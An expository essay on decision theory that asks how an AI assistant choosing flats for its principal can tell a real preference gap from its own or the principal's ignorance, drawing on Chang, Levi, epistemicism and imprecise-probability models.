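# Telling genuine incomparability apart from uncertainty about a principal's preferences

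## What separates a missing preference from an unknown one?

To have a preference is to like one thing more than another. Decision theory, the part of philosophy and economics that studies rational choice, usually assumes that for any two options a person either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Under this assumption, anyone acting on that person's behalf only has to learn how that person ranks the options. Many philosophers and economists doubt the assumption. If they are right, an AI system that acts for someone and finds no ranking may have failed to learn it, or the person may not have one.

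Take an assistant that must choose between two flats for its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. One flat is beautiful. The other is plain and costs €300 a month less. The assistant knows a good deal about the principal's taste and budget, and it still has no ranking of the two. There are at least five explanations:

- The principal prefers one of the flats and would say so if asked, but the assistant has not learned which.
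- The principal prefers one of the flats without knowing it. A week in each would bring the preference out.
- The principal is indifferent. The two flats come out exactly level, and the smallest improvement to either would decide the matter.
- The principal has a preference gap: they neither prefer one flat nor regard the two as equal.
- The principal has been answering carelessly, perhaps clicking through the assistant's questions during a phone call, and the answers contradict one another.

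Missing and unknown preferences can overlap. For example, a principal may lack a preference, and the assistant may not know whether one exists.

An assistant that mistakes a missing preference for an unknown one will keep asking questions that have no answer, or will act on a preference it made up. If it instead mistakes an unknown preference for a missing one, it will pick a flat arbitrarily when one more question would have shown which flat its principal wanted.

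### Preference, indifference and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) shows how one relation can define the others. A ≽ B means that the principal likes A at least as much as B. The principal strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The principal is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold. Completeness is the assumption that A ≽ B or B ≽ A holds for every pair of options. When neither holds, there is a preference gap and the two options are incomparable, whatever the source of the gap.

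Completeness is a strong assumption. Cailloux and Destercke (2017) recall in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built their theory of expected utility on it, thought it "very dubious" that the idealisation was appropriate. In ordinary life, people often don't need complete preferences. Someone who knows which of five flats they like best, for example, doesn't need to rank the other four.

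Whether preferences can have gaps depends on what we mean by a preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice. On that definition, a principal who signs the lease for the cheap flat prefers it (or at least likes it no less), which leaves no room for a gap. Gaps make sense only if a preference is a state of mind that may or may not lie behind a choice. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) similarly notes that it is natural to think of psychological preference as incomplete, but not revealed preference, the kind we infer from choices.

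Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) shows that an observer who looks only at choices misses differences in the preferences behind them. Suppose someone books a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon, found the two incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or found them incomparable at first and come to prefer Lisbon after thinking it over. The observer sees the same booking in each case. An assistant meant to serve what its principal cares about therefore needs a psychological notion of preference, even if choices supply most of its evidence.

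Whether the flats are incomparable depends on the chooser's preferences, not on how different beauty and money are. Beauty and money differ just as much when the beautiful flat costs only €5 more, and most people would then take it without hesitation. In Wang's example, three apples and four oranges against one apple and seven oranges is a trade-off for everybody, but one shopper may be exactly indifferent between the bundles while another has a preference gap, even though the difference between apples and oranges is the same for both.

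Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells her example, in which neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. The example adds a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each a little worse than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small difference in one dimension cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Several philosophers have objected to this argument.

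The dispute over parity matters less to the assistant than one might expect. If the principal has no preference between the flats, the assistant has no ranking to learn, whether the flats are on a par or cannot be compared at all. But parity is primarily a claim about value, and a person can prefer one of two things that are on a par. On the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two options are on a par precisely when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. So an assistant that knew the flats were on a par would still have to find out whether its principal leaned towards one of them.

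### The small-improvement test

A principal who is indifferent between two options and one who has a preference gap will both favor neither option. The standard way to tell these cases apart is to improve one option slightly and see whether the principal then prefers it. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the improved version a sweetening, meaning an option just like the original except that it is certainly better in one dimension the person cares about.

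Suppose the landlord of the cheap flat takes €20 a month off the rent. Call the cheap flat A, the discounted version A+, and the beautiful flat B. The test needs three findings:

1. The principal prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. The principal prefers A+ to A.
3. The principal does not prefer A+ to B.

Suppose the principal were indifferent between A and B. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B by transitivity (if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z). B ≽ A+ cannot also hold, because together with A ≽ B it would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the second finding. An indifferent principal would therefore strictly prefer A+ to B, but by the third finding this principal does not, so the principal is not indifferent. Since the first finding rules out a preference in either direction, only a preference gap remains.

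According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the Small Improvement Argument in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In the best-known example, from Joseph Raz in 1986, a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Chang later gave the argument its name.

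A failed test, in which sweetening one option does not make the principal prefer it, rules out equality but not ignorance. Suppose that the principal, after living in both flats, would value the beautiful one at 70 points and the cheap one at 64, and that €20 a month is worth one point. Today the principal and the assistant know only that each flat's value lies somewhere between 55 and 80. A discount of €20 a month raises the cheap flat's value to 65, but they cannot say which flat is better either before or after the discount. To both of them this looks like a preference gap, although the beautiful flat was better the whole time.

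The first finding is unreliable because the test treats the principal's report of no preference as a fact. A hidden preference can easily survive a small discount. *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that rationality requires that if you prefer one thing to another, you would pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. A discount smaller than that amount wouldn't change the preference. Ignorance can also weaken the verdict on equality. If both flats were really worth 70 points, the discount would put the cheap one ahead, but an unsure principal might not notice. So when the evidence consists of reports, a failed test shows only that the principal does not *know* the flats to be equal.

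It still matters who takes the test. If the assistant runs it on its own estimates, a failure may reflect only how little the assistant knows. If it asks the principal, and the principal answers attentively and honestly that they cannot say, either before or after the discount, then the assistant has ruled out the simplest explanation, that the principal knew the ranking all along. Either the principal has no ranking or they have one they don't know about. Epistemicists hold that the second is always the case. *The small improvement argument* (2008) adds a third possibility, contending that the test cannot separate incomparability from vagueness in the words "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as". On that view, the principal's case is like that of a man with thinning hair, where it is neither true nor false that he is bald.

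The improvement has to be small, but large enough that the principal clearly prefers the sweetened flat to the original. The derivation relies on transitivity, which looks doubtful where people cannot perceive the steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives the classic case of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent at every step and still much prefer the first cup to the last. A ten-cent discount on the flat would therefore prove little.

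Careless answers cause a different problem, because an inattentive principal can fail the test or pass it by accident. Conversely, an assistant that sees only a principal's choices could easily mistake a real preference gap for inattention. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers people who must choose between incomparable options. They may fall back on a secondary criterion, often with a random element, which makes a fully rational person look like someone who makes mistakes.

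### Not yet ranked, or not rankable

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished tentative incompleteness from assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative when a person has not yet ranked two options but may do so after more thought or with more information. For example, a principal choosing between two flats might say "ask me after the second viewing." Incompleteness is assertive when the person judges that the options cannot be ranked, as when a principal has seen both flats three times, knows every bill, and says that there is no ranking them.

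Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness does not match the distinction between unknown and missing preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences sorts gaps by how they could close. Some can close in only one way, typically because a complete ranking already exists and the person can discover it by observation or introspection. Others could close in several ways, and it is not yet determined which ranking will result. Others cannot close at all. "Ask me after the second viewing" could describe either of the first two kinds. The viewing may reveal what the principal wanted all along, or it may produce a new preference that would have been different if it had rained that afternoon. In the second case the incompleteness is tentative, but there is no preference yet for the assistant to learn. A person who asserts that two flats cannot be ranked may also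 be wrong about their own mind. Sen's distinction describes where people are in their deliberation, which is useful but inconclusive evidence about whether a ranking exists.

Cailloux and Destercke ask whether incompleteness is "absence of knowledge or knowledge of absence". On what they call the epistemic reading, an incomplete set of preferences is a partial description of a complete ranking, while on the ontic reading the preferences themselves are incomplete.

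Two examples show the difference. In the first, options have scores on three criteria, and one option counts as at least as good as another if it matches or beats it on two criteria and does not trail by two or more points on any. Under this rule, neither (0, 0, 2) nor (1, 1, 0) is at least as good as the other, because (1, 1, 0) trails by two points on the third criterion and (0, 0, 2) wins on only one. No further information would change that, since the whole rule is already known. In the second example, an analyst knows only that a person prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and assumes that a score two options share makes no difference to how they compare. It follows that the person prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but nothing follows about (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2). The analyst lacks the data to compare them, and further answers from the person could provide it.

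The same fact also supports different conclusions on the two readings. Suppose the assistant is comparing three flats, a, b and c, and has learned that the principal prefers neither b nor c to a. If the principal has a complete ranking without ties, the assistant can conclude that they prefer a to both b and c. If the ranking may have gaps, it can conclude only that they do not prefer either b or c to a.

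Cailloux and Destercke add that the answer affects which information one should collect. They do not work out how, but the example of the flats suggests a way. If a ranking exists, "I can't say" means the assistant has failed to measure it and should ask better questions or arrange another viewing. If there may be a gap, "I can't say" could be what the assistant needs to record, so the principal must have a way to give that answer. A single neutral button would not be enough. The model in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses one neutral response for ties, abstentions, refusals and incomparability, and an assistant with only that button could not tell an indifferent principal from one with a gap.

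Researchers have not always distinguished a missing preference from an unknown one. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a computing paper on a university admissions platform, separates incomparability from indifference but describes incomparability as "lack of information", which defines it as a kind of uncertainty. Tsoukiàs and Vincke, in *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory*, had already looked for a logic that could represent both lack of information and conflicting preferences. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to systems that learn a person's goals from comparisons. Their set-up lets the person prefer either option, declare indifference or declare incomparability. They attribute incomparability either to incomplete data, an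 ambiguous question or some irrationality, or to a real conflict between the person's objectives. They observe that practical systems do not separate these two kinds of cause and instead discard the comparisons the person could not decide.

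## Could every apparent preference gap be the principal's own ignorance?

If epistemicists are right, a principal who cannot rank two flats always has a ranking they don't know about, and everyone who reports a preference gap is mistaken. Philosophers have mostly argued about a related question, whether two careers, artists or desserts must be exactly as good as each other if neither is *better*. Their arguments only partly apply to preferences.

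### Four accounts of a hard comparison

Suppose the rent of the plain flat varies while the beautiful flat stays as it is. The beautiful flat is better for the principal when the plain one is €5 a month cheaper, and the plain one is better when it is €1,000 cheaper. For discounts between roughly €200 and €400, nobody can say which is better, however long they think about it. There are four main explanations for this.

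- Epistemicists hold that at one exact discount, say €317.42, the flats are equally good. Below it the beautiful flat is better and above it the plain one is, but nobody can find out where the point lies.
- Incomparabilists hold that neither flat is better, that they are not equally good, and that no other comparison holds between them.
- Defenders of parity agree that neither is better and that they are not equal, but hold that the flats still compare. They are on a par.
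- Vagueness theorists hold that "better than" has no exact boundary, so that in the middle range it is neither true nor false that the plain flat is better.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out that everyone on this list except the defender of parity assumes what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis: if two things are comparable, then one is better or they are equally good. Chang thinks the ordinary meaning of "comparable" leaves this open, though one could make the thesis true by definition. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would overlook a relation and call any two equally good things incomparable, and people who stop at three relations may have overlooked another.

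"Incomparable" has a narrower meaning in this debate than it has for preferences. It means that no comparison of value holds, in whatever respect is at issue, such as creativity or goodness as a career. (Isaac Levi uses the word differently again, for an unresolved conflict in which each of the usual rankings remains admissible.)

### Authority over one's own taste

The small-improvement test starts from the judgement that neither option is better, and epistemicists ask how anyone can be sure of that. The options in hard cases are very unlike each other, which makes them difficult to judge. Perhaps people are only entitled to conclude that they are uncertain. Chang takes this objection seriously and answers it with a case in which ignorance seems out of the question. Someone tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant jasmine tea. The argument runs as follows:

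1. The drinker knows everything relevant to which cup tastes better to them.
2. The drinker has first-person authority on this question, meaning that their own considered judgement settles what is true.
3. The drinker judges that neither cup tastes better. They also judge that a slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first jasmine, but not better than the coffee.
4. So these judgements are true, and by the small-improvement test the coffee and the first jasmine don't taste equally good to the drinker either.

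An epistemicist who resists has to say that a person may be unable, even in principle, to know which of two drinks tastes better to them, which Chang finds hard to believe.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Chang doesn't claim that it holds without exception. For example, one more grain of sugar may make a drink sweeter without the drinker noticing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested another difficulty to her. When he compared whiskeys, his memory of the first was fading by the time he tasted the second. Chang responds by switching to an example of two dresses hanging side by side, which can be compared without relying on memory.

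Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) uses the example of a diner comparing lemon sorbet with apple pie, whose judgement settles which is tastier only to within a margin of error. If a dollop of cream improves the pie by less than that margin, Chang advises adding more cream and some cinnamon until the pie is definitely tastier than before.

The extra cream ensures that the improved pie ranks above the plain pie, but it doesn't make the diner any better at comparing pie with sorbet, where the margin of error may well be wider. People can usually detect smaller differences in brightness between two red lamps than between a red lamp and a blue one. Similarly, an improvement could be obvious when the diner compares two slices of pie but too small to notice when the diner compares pie with sorbet.

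Epistemicists also have a general argument that people are not always in a position to know their own condition. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are, and argues that almost no condition is luminous. Suppose a drinker clearly likes the coffee better than the tea, and the coffee is diluted one drop at a time until they clearly like it less. They can't detect any difference from a single drop, so after each one they are almost as confident as before that they like the coffee better. Knowledge has to be reliable, so if they know at some stage that they like the coffee better, they must still like it better one drop later.

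Suppose the drinker always knows when they like the coffee better. At the start they like it better, so they know it, so they still like it better after one drop. They know that too, so they still like it better after two drops, and so on until the coffee is brown water. But they don't like brown water better than tea. So at some stage the drinker likes the coffee better and is in no position to know it.

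*Parity versus Ignorance* (Schulz 2023) supports epistemicism with an anti-luminosity argument about betterness, and links the ignorance to people's limited capacity to discriminate and reflect. The paper also replies to the appeal to first-person authority. If authority means that people cannot be ignorant of any fact about their own taste, the anti-luminosity argument refutes it, provided that knowledge requires the reliability that Williamson demands.

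Chang's later version is harder to refute because it already allows for mistakes near the boundary. The remaining disagreement is about how much ignorance there is. An epistemicist needs ignorance across the whole middle range, from €200 to €400 in the case of the flats, but the drop-by-drop argument establishes only that there is some. The argument also leaves open whether a ranking exists. If almost no condition is luminous, then having no preference is not luminous either, so a person could be in a gap without being able to know it.

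### Beyond taste

An epistemicist might concede the case of coffee and tea but still attribute apparent gaps to ignorance when comparing careers, artists and moral duties, where nobody has first-person authority. One of Chang's replies concerns an appointments committee comparing the written work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea. The members read everything, collect opinions from around the world and argue at length, and they conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang says this is different from being unable to decide. The committee has positive evidence that neither is better, and an epistemicist has to explain why careful people so regularly get this wrong. That is a fair demand, though the difficulty of comparing unlike things partly explains such mistakes.

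A second reply relies on a general assumption rather than a judgement about a particular pair. Assume that adding one euro to the discount could never take the plain flat straight from being worse to being better. Then at some discount between €5 and €1,000, it must be neither. If the flats were equally good at that discount, fifty cents more would make the plain flat better and fifty cents less would make it worse. Those two discounts are one euro apart, which contradicts the assumption, so the flats are not equally good there either. An epistemicist will deny the assumption and say that one euro does make the difference, at a point nobody can identify.

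*Hard Choices* adds that decisions call for practical certainty, which is less than knowledge. Someone on the way to work can be so sure they switched off the kitchen light that turning back would be irrational, though they would need to be far more confident that they hadn't left a baby in the car. Chang argues that people can likewise be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. Such certainty may justify treating the options as unranked when a decision is due, but it is weak evidence that no ranking exists, because people who are practically certain they switched off a light sometimes find it still on.

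Neither side has a decisive argument, so much depends on which view is simpler and explains more. Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, argues that all goods are commensurable, meaning that for any two goods, either one is better or they are equally good. Forrester also argues that epistemicists leave less structure among values unexplained, and that only they can adequately explain when goods appear incommensurable and when they don't. The appeal to simplicity has some force, because a complete ranking is simpler than one with gaps. But if the exact point of equality is €317.42, we also need an explanation of why it isn't €290.

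### The chaining argument

If Chang is right about authority over taste, it shows only that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all false. The items could still be either incomparable or on a par. To decide between these, Chang uses a line of ever-worse sculptors, from Michelangelo down to one she calls Talentlessi, who is plainly worse than Mozart. The argument is that since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo. This assumes the small-change principle, that a small change in a single respect never makes a comparable pair incomparable. It also assumes that there is a line in which each sculptor differs from the next by no more than such a change.

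Chang accepts that the small-change principle has exceptions. Suppose nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, and one state of affairs counts as better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. If two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in the other, the states are incomparable. Raising the first person's well-being in the second state from 9 to 10 makes that state better, so one small change is enough to make the two states comparable.

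Chang therefore limits the principle to comparisons in which people weigh one consideration against another. Incomparability remains possible when they follow a fixed rule like the one about well-being.

A chain of small changes in only one respect may also be hard to find. If a lawyer's salary rises bit by bit from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the job also makes the lawyer one of the rich, so salary is no longer the only thing that changes. Chang needs just one chain without such a break, and thinks the sculptors provide it.

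Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument looks like a sorites paradox. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so after enough steps it follows that a millionaire is not rich. The reasoning fails because "rich" is vague. Chang had anticipated this objection and argued that hard cases are not borderline cases of "better than". Elson replies that "comparable" could be the vague term instead. Some sculptors could be definitely incomparable with Mozart and others definitely comparable with him, with no exact point where one group ends and the other begins. The small-change principle would then seem compelling for the same reason that "one more pound never makes a person rich" does, and it would be just as unreliable.

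If the boundary is exact, the argument has a different problem. The small-change principle by itself rules out an exact boundary, so anyone who believes in one will reject the principle, and the long chain of sculptors adds nothing to the argument. Elson concludes only that chaining cannot establish parity, not that parity is false.

The objection seems right, but it doesn't support epistemicism. Elson finds Chang's separate argument against ignorance convincing. The chaining argument is about how to describe two options once we agree that the usual rankings fail, so someone who rejects it can still believe that there is no ranking of Mozart and Michelangelo to discover.

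### Vagueness with and without ignorance

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang says that most people writing in the area favour some form of indeterminacy, usually vagueness, over parity. She lists Ryan Wasserman among them, for his 2004 paper *Indeterminacy, Ignorance and the Possibility of Parity*. Supervaluationism, the best-developed version of the view, holds that there are many acceptable ways to make "better than" precise. One gives more weight to beauty and another to money. The plain flat is better only if it is better on all of them. Each way yields a complete ranking, so it is true that either one flat is better or they are equal. But in a hard case the rankings disagree, so it is not true that the plain flat is better, that the other flat is better, or that they are equal.

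Chang has two main reasons for distinguishing hard cases from vague ones. First, people inclined to call Herbert, a borderline bald man, bald are equally inclined to call him not bald, whereas the committee is inclined to deny that Aye is more talented but not to affirm it. Second, the two kinds of case are settled differently. If Jack and Jill have to sort people into "bald" and "not bald" when nothing depends on the result, they may flip a coin for Herbert. They don't really disagree if they sort him differently, but they do disagree if they give different answers about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, and they can argue about it.

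Zeller (2025), in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, denies that anyone can settle even whether Herbert is bald by flipping a coin. Herbert resembles people who are clearly bald and also people who clearly aren't. Those resemblances are reasons on each side, and they remain after Jack makes an arbitrary ruling. If Zeller is right, the contrast Chang relies on disappears, and vagueness is again a possible explanation of hard comparisons, though it would take further argument to show that it is the correct one.

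Whether vagueness involves ignorance is a separate dispute. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* considers a glass that is two-thirds full. Someone who can see exactly how much water is in it may still not want to answer yes or no when asked whether it is "pretty full". On this view, they hesitate because of how the words work, and more knowledge wouldn't help. A principal who hesitates over which flat is better may be in a similar position.

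Epistemicists about vagueness hold that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and that we cannot know what it is. In *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, Flanigan and Halstead (2018) argue that if the hard cases in the small-improvement test are borderline cases of vague words, and if epistemicism is true, then the options are comparable after all. They don't set out to defend either condition.

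Even granting both, the conclusion needs further argument, because exact but unknowable boundaries are compatible with a gap. There could be one hidden discount at which the beautiful flat stops being better, another at which the plain flat starts being better, and incomparability in between. Flanigan and Halstead give two reasons to prefer a single hidden point of equality.

The first reason is that if the flats were equally good at some discount, one of them would be better at every other discount, and there would be no gap. So anyone who believes in the gap has to say that the options in it are *definitely* not equal, although it often seems uncertain whether, for example, two artists are equally creative. For the second reason, suppose that one musician, Elton, is just on the creative side of the hidden line between being creative and not being creative, and another, Freddie, is just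 on the other side. Then Elton is more creative than Freddie, even though the comparison between them looks as hard as any. This also counts against parity, which was supposed to hold in just such cases.

They also argue that the complaint about hidden boundaries applies to their opponents. Believers in parity must say where parity begins, and deciding whether the flats become on a par at a discount of €198 or €203 is as hard as answering the original question. If believers in parity reply that the boundary is exact but unknowable, it is hard to see why they found a single hidden point of equality so incredible. This is a good answer to people who find epistemicism absurd. It does less to show that there is no gap, because a gap can exist even if its edges are hidden.

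### Better for someone, or preferred by them

Most of these arguments concern value rather than preference. Chang notes that Ronald de Sousa's 1974 version of the small-improvement argument was about preference and indifference, and that other philosophers later applied it to rational judgements and moral requirements. An apparent gap could be due to ignorance in one version but not in another. Suppose the plain flat is better for the principal, who would sleep well there and worry less about money. It doesn't follow that the principal prefers it. Even if Forrester is right that all goods are commensurable, this would guarantee complete preferences only for someone who knew how every pair compared and always preferred the better one.

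Ignorance about value doesn't fully explain a failed small-improvement test either. Suppose a principal is unsure which of two flats is better but can put exact probabilities on how good each would be. If they compare the flats by expected value, they will either prefer one or be exactly indifferent, and if they are indifferent, taking €20 off one flat's rent will make them prefer it. A principal who still has no preference after the discount isn't comparing the flats this way. Ignorance may explain why they can't say which flat is better, but it doesn't fully explain why they prefer neither.

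An epistemicist about preference has to make the stronger claim that, for every pair of options, each person has a preference or is exactly indifferent, even where no amount of reflection would reveal it. Facts about sleep and money can make one flat better without anybody knowing, but a preference has to depend on something about the person, such as their feelings, their judgements, or how they are disposed to choose. If none of these favours either flat, and the person would pick one at random when pressed, there seems to be nothing for a hidden preference to consist in.

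Epistemicism about vague words doesn't show that every apparent preference gap is ignorance. It implies that "the principal prefers the beautiful flat" is either true or false, but it allows that sentence, "the principal prefers the plain flat" and "the principal is indifferent" to all be false. A person could therefore have a preference gap with exact boundaries that nobody can locate.

First-person authority is also strongest in cases of taste. These cases are central to questions about preferences, because "tastes better to me now" is much closer to an ordinary preference than "is the better career" is. Chang's opponents can still treat the taste of coffee as a special case that tells us little about careers. First-person authority is more limited when a decision depends partly on predictions. A principal renting a flat speaks with authority about which one they prefer today, but with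 much less about which one they will be happy in next winter. Many apparent gaps probably do come from this kind of ignorance, but it is much less plausible that all of them do.

### Ignorance that inquiry could remove

Even if epistemicism is true about preferences as well as value, some cases of ignorance are very different from others. Flanigan and Halstead describe two carrots, one of which is locked in a safe. Nobody can say which is longer, but only because nobody has opened the safe. A person may also fail to compare two things because they haven't thought hard enough about what the comparison involves. In the cases that interest epistemicists, people have all the information and understand the question, but still cannot answer it.

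A principal choosing between two flats may lack several kinds of knowledge. They may not have seen the heating bills or thought about how much time they spend at home, but a document or an hour's reflection would fix that. Other things they can learn only by living in a flat, after they have signed the lease. Even a principal who knows all this, having lived in both flats, might be unable to rank them. An epistemicist would say that a ranking still exists. But nobody could find it by asking or observing the principal, so someone choosing on the principal's behalf couldn't follow it.

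So an epistemicist who gives up the distinction between missing and unknown preferences needs to distinguish instead between ignorance that inquiry could remove and ignorance that it could not. It won't always be clear which kind someone has. Epistemicists accept that there are borderline cases of borderline cases, in which people don't know whether they could know. A principal who has been thinking about two flats for a month may not know whether another week would help.

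## Does a set of probabilities or utilities say which of the two it represents?

When an assistant can't rank two flats for its principal, the usual way to record that is with a range instead of a single number. For example, the assistant records that the principal gives beauty a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, instead of exactly 0.53, and ranks one flat above another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. But the range could mean either that the principal has one exact weight that the assistant hasn't learned, or that the principal has no exact weight.

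### Sets and the rules for using them

Standard decision theory describes a person with two functions. A probability function gives their degree of belief in each possible outcome, and a utility function gives how much they value it. Multiplying the two for each outcome and adding up the results gives an option's expected utility. Expected utilities are ordinary numbers, so for any two options either one has the higher number or they are equal, which makes the person's preferences complete.

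A credal set replaces the single probability function with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member has exact opinions and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs. A utility set does the same for what a person values. Under the unanimity rule, one option ranks above another only if it has the higher expected utility on every function in the set. If the functions rank two options differently, the options stay unranked.

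Even a huge set can produce some rankings. Suppose all we know about someone is that they like a sea view best, a garden view next and a view of a car park least. Their utility set contains every function that respects this order. A lottery with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three views ranks above one with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% (numbers from an example by Cailloux and Destercke), because it moves 10 percentage points from the worst view to the best. But a lottery with chances of 70%, 0% and 30% has a higher chance of both the best view and the worst, so unanimity doesn't rank it against either of the others.

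The two flats need a much smaller set. This time, call the beautiful flat A and the cheap one B. A has 10 points for beauty and none for cheapness, or (10, 0) for short, and B is (0, 10). The principal's overall score for a flat is

w × beauty + (1 − w) × cheapness,

where w is the weight on beauty. A scores 10w and B scores 10 − 10w, so A's lead over B is 20w − 10. If w can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the lead runs from −2 to +2. Some weights favour A and others favour B, so the pair is unranked.

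If A improves by one point on both counts, to (11, 1), its overall score rises by one point whatever w is, because the two weights add up to 1. Its lead then runs from −1 to +3, so the pair is still unranked. If A instead improves by three points on both counts, its lead runs from +1 to +5, and A scores higher at every weight.

Unanimity is a rule for ranking options, while Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, defends a rule for choosing among them. An option is E-admissible if at least one probability function and one utility function from the sets together make it the best available option. Levi holds that a rational person chooses only E-admissible options. If several options are E-admissible, the person may use a further test, such as picking the one with the best worst case.

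The two rules can give different results once there is a third flat. Let C have 4.5 points for beauty and 4.5 for cheapness, so that it scores 4.5 whatever the weight. At a weight of 0.4, A scores only 4, so C beats it. At 0.6, B scores only 4, so C beats B. Neither A nor B is therefore unanimously better than C. But at every weight, at least one of A and B scores 5 or more, so C is never the best of the three and is not E-admissible.

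Seidenfeld points out in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that choices between pairs don't generally determine which options are E-admissible from a longer menu. C is E-admissible against A alone and against B alone, but not against both together. Theorists disagree about whether it's rational to choose an option like C. In the terms Levi uses in *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities* (2000), "quasi-Bayesians" like himself reject it, "maximalists" allow it, and "maximiners", who go by the worst case, require it. If an assistant's principal has one unknown weight, however, C is certainly not the principal's favourite, although the assistant can't rank it below either A or B.

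### One unknown number or many permissible ones

Levi distinguishes imprecision from indeterminacy. A person's probability for rain is imprecise if they have an exact one that other people, and perhaps they themselves, haven't fully specified. It is indeterminate if they don't have an exact one. A set of functions can represent either. On what Levi calls the "black box" reading, its members are rival hypotheses about what is in the person's head, only one of which is true. On the "permissibility" reading, the person may use any member to evaluate their options, and none is uniquely correct.

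In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) compares exact beliefs to marbles and indeterminate ones to clouds. A marble has an exact mass even if our scales are poor, but a cloud has no exact boundary, so its mass would be somewhat indefinite even with perfect equipment.

Levi thinks that even superhuman reasoners should sometimes have indeterminate beliefs, because an exact probability would be arbitrary given their evidence. He doesn't attribute this indeterminacy to a failure of memory, computing power or self-knowledge, and the reasoners may know that their beliefs are indeterminate.

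Statisticians have a parallel dispute. Robust Bayesians assume that there is one exact but unknown probability distribution behind the set, while Peter Walley used sets to model beliefs without assuming this. Suppose a ticket pays €100 if it rains tomorrow. On Walley's approach, someone might buy the ticket for up to €30, sell it for €50 or more, and do neither at prices in between. A robust Bayesian would add that the person has a single fair price in that range, but that it is unknown. Both could represent the person's beliefs with the same set of probabilities of rain, from 0.3 to 0.5.

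Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem shows that the difference between the two can affect what it makes sense to choose. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Nobody who follows a single probability for each colour would have both preferences. If they think red is more likely than black, they must think "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow", because yellow adds the same amount to each. This is true even if they don't know what their probabilities are. But if every probability of black from 0 to 2/3 is permissible, all of these bets are E-admissible, and Levi's rule allows the common pattern.

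The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Katie Steele with pointing out that this defence works only if the beliefs really are indeterminate. It also describes a rival explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in which people who suspect that anyone offering them a bet has an advantage could choose the same way even if all their probabilities were exact. So the Ellsberg choices count against a single fixed probability, but they don't rule it out.

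### The same flats on both readings

The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 could mean that the principal has one weight somewhere in it, or that every weight in it is permissible for them. Unanimity depends only on which weights are in the set, so it gives the same rankings either way. A and B are unranked and stay unranked after a one-point improvement to one of them, but after a three-point improvement the improved option ranks higher. A positive result on the small-improvement test is this same pattern, so an assistant that runs the test on its own model can't tell the two readings apart.

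The two readings predict different answers to further questions. Suppose the principal has a weight of 0.53 and knows their own tastes well enough to answer.

- Between A and B, they prefer A, so the assistant learns that the weight is above 0.5.
- Between A and an even cheaper flat, (0, 12), they prefer the cheaper one, so the weight is below 12/22, or about 0.545.
- Between A and (0, 11), they prefer A, so the weight is above 11/21, or about 0.524.

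Three answers have reduced the width of the range from 0.2 to about 0.02, and more questions would reduce it further.

Now suppose that every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, and that the principal can report having no preference. They would report no preference all three times. For example, A's lead over (0, 12) runs from −3.2 to +1.2. The assistant has learned something about how wide the range is, but the range hasn't shrunk, and repeating the questions won't shrink it.

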